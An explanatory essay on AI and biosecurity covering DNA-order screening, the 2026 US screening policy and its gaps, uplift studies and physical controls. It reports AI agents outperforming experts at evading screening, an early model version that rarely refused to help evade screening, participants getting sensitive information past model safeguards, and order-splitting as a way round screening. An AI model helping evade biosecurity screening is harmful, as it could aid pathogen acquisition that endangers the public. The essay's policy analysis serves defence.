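Comparing sequences works best when the attacker orders a known pathogen unchanged. AI models can now design proteins that keep their function but have very different sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the harmless example of a working AI-designed fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to its closest known relative. A supplier that looks for close matches could miss a toxin redesigned in the same way. On ABC-Bench, a set of tests that included evading screening, every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert.

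Safeguards on models can help stop people from evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's newest model that rarely refused to help evade screening when OpenAI had switched off its separate biology filters. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and the version with full safeguards refused every such request. Nobody can make the same correction to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so DNA suppliers will also need software that recognises what a sequence does.

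### What US rules require

Screening of DNA orders in the United States was voluntary until recently. On November 5, 2026, the government published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which takes effect in stages until October 2027. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting in *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers and screen orders.

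Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps:

- It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could divide an order for shorter pieces among several suppliers.
- It applies only to federally funded researchers and only in the United States.
- It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back, but don't have to.
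- The National Institute of Standards and Technology must enforce it without enough extra money.

The screening policy covers only federal grantees, which is probably its most serious gap, since an attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal grant. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all customers once they have to screen some. That is plausible for large companies, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that Congress could extend screening to other buyers and that the text of such a law already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that the industry supports binding rules and that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

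Even if most DNA suppliers screened their orders, some dangerous orders could still get through. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen and 90% of those recognise the sequence, 72% of suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that filled it. That chance would fall to 28% if the first refusal always led to an investigation that stopped the attacker, so reporting refused orders may matter as much as refusing them.

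### Laboratories and equipment

After getting the DNA, an attacker still has to turn it into a living pathogen, which takes equipment, a place to work and practical skill. US controls at this stage are narrow. Select agent registration applies only to listed organisms, and an attacker working in secret would not register. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so screening DNA orders would not catch those changes.

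Robots could make practical skill less of an obstacle. In three ABC-Bench experiments, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person who could not do this by hand might be able to do it with such a robot. Automation could also allow a new control, because a company that runs experiments for customers could check its customers and their requests, as DNA suppliers do. These checks would not cover someone who owned a robot.

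### What models add for novices

Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. They help show which obstacle remains for an attacker without training. Three of the main ones are:

| Task | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning steps toward a biological threat | 100 | GPT-4 (2023) | Slight gain in accuracy, not statistically significant |
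| Laboratory work modelled on parts of building a virus | 153 | Mid-2025 models | No significant effect on completing the tasks, modest gains in partial progress |
| Biology problems on a computer | 57 | Mostly early to mid-2025 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone |

OpenAI ran the first study. The laboratory trial, from February 2026, randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI models. It found no significant effect, which suggests that written advice did not replace hands-on skill. But a trial of this size could miss a fairly large difference if few people in either group completed the tasks.

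For the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited ten people without a science background and 47 with scientific and programming experience. Participants worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The 95% interval for the gain was wide, from 2.63 to 6.87 times, but even the lower end is a large effect.

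Novices with models also outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held them back. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice using models might gain more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

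Models seem to help much more with knowledge than with laboratory work, though critics cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* think this understates the danger. They argue that people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, and showed that newer models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. This does not prove that a novice could follow the instructions. The example also depends on buying DNA, which screening could prevent.

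People with basic university training may be a greater concern than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Junior researchers using CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for planning gene editing, carried out successful experiments. A trial of people with some laboratory experience would provide more evidence about this group than another trial of beginners.

The results are also getting old. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so people can already download models better than those in both 2026 studies. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability in GPT-6.2 Astra over its recent predecessors, but a comparison with recent models reveals little about progress since mid-2025. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the model's evaluations included how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry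 out alone. Simulations leave out spilled samples and contaminated cultures, so only new trials in real laboratories can show whether the practical barrier still holds.

### The case for physical controls

The main argument for physical controls is that they work the same way whether a model is open or closed. A supplier that refuses to make smallpox DNA stops a customer whether they used a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Physical controls also keep working after other developers match the restricted model's capabilities.

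Suppose half of would-be biological attackers need to order DNA, and screening stops 72% of those. Screening then removes 36% of the risk from outsiders for as long as it remains in force. By comparison, a five-month delay removes about 8% over five years if nothing else changes. The 36% figure depends on the first assumption, which is invented, and would fall if models made screening easier to evade.

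This argument applies only when attackers cannot avoid a step that someone else can see, and cyberattacks usually have no such step. A hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, and can copy an attack to thousands of targets at almost no cost. The nearest equivalent is the hardware that runs the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would have to rent computing power to use it, and the rental company could check its customers. But the company might not be able to tell an attack from ordinary programming, and smaller models that run on a home computer reach similar ability within about a year. Physical controls on biology therefore give no reason to relax restrictions on models that can be used for hacking.

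The argument would also fail for biology if attackers had a cheap, fast and hidden way to get a pathogen. Partial routes already exist, since an attacker can collect some bacteria from nature, such as anthrax from dead livestock, or use a benchtop machine bought before the new policy. Neither supplies everything needed for a pandemic virus, which is much harder to make than a bacterial culture. If a model and a cheap robot could do the rest without an outside supplier, screening would lose most of its value.

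DNA screening also does nothing about chemical weapons. Researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Someone would still have to make the chemical, so a similar control would have to apply to chemical suppliers.

Insiders are harder to stop at any of these points. A scientist at a respected institution passes the customer check, has a plausible reason for the order and already knows how to do the work. A two-person rule in the laboratory would probably do more than screening to stop that scientist. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also protect people from a pathogen that got past every check or arose naturally.
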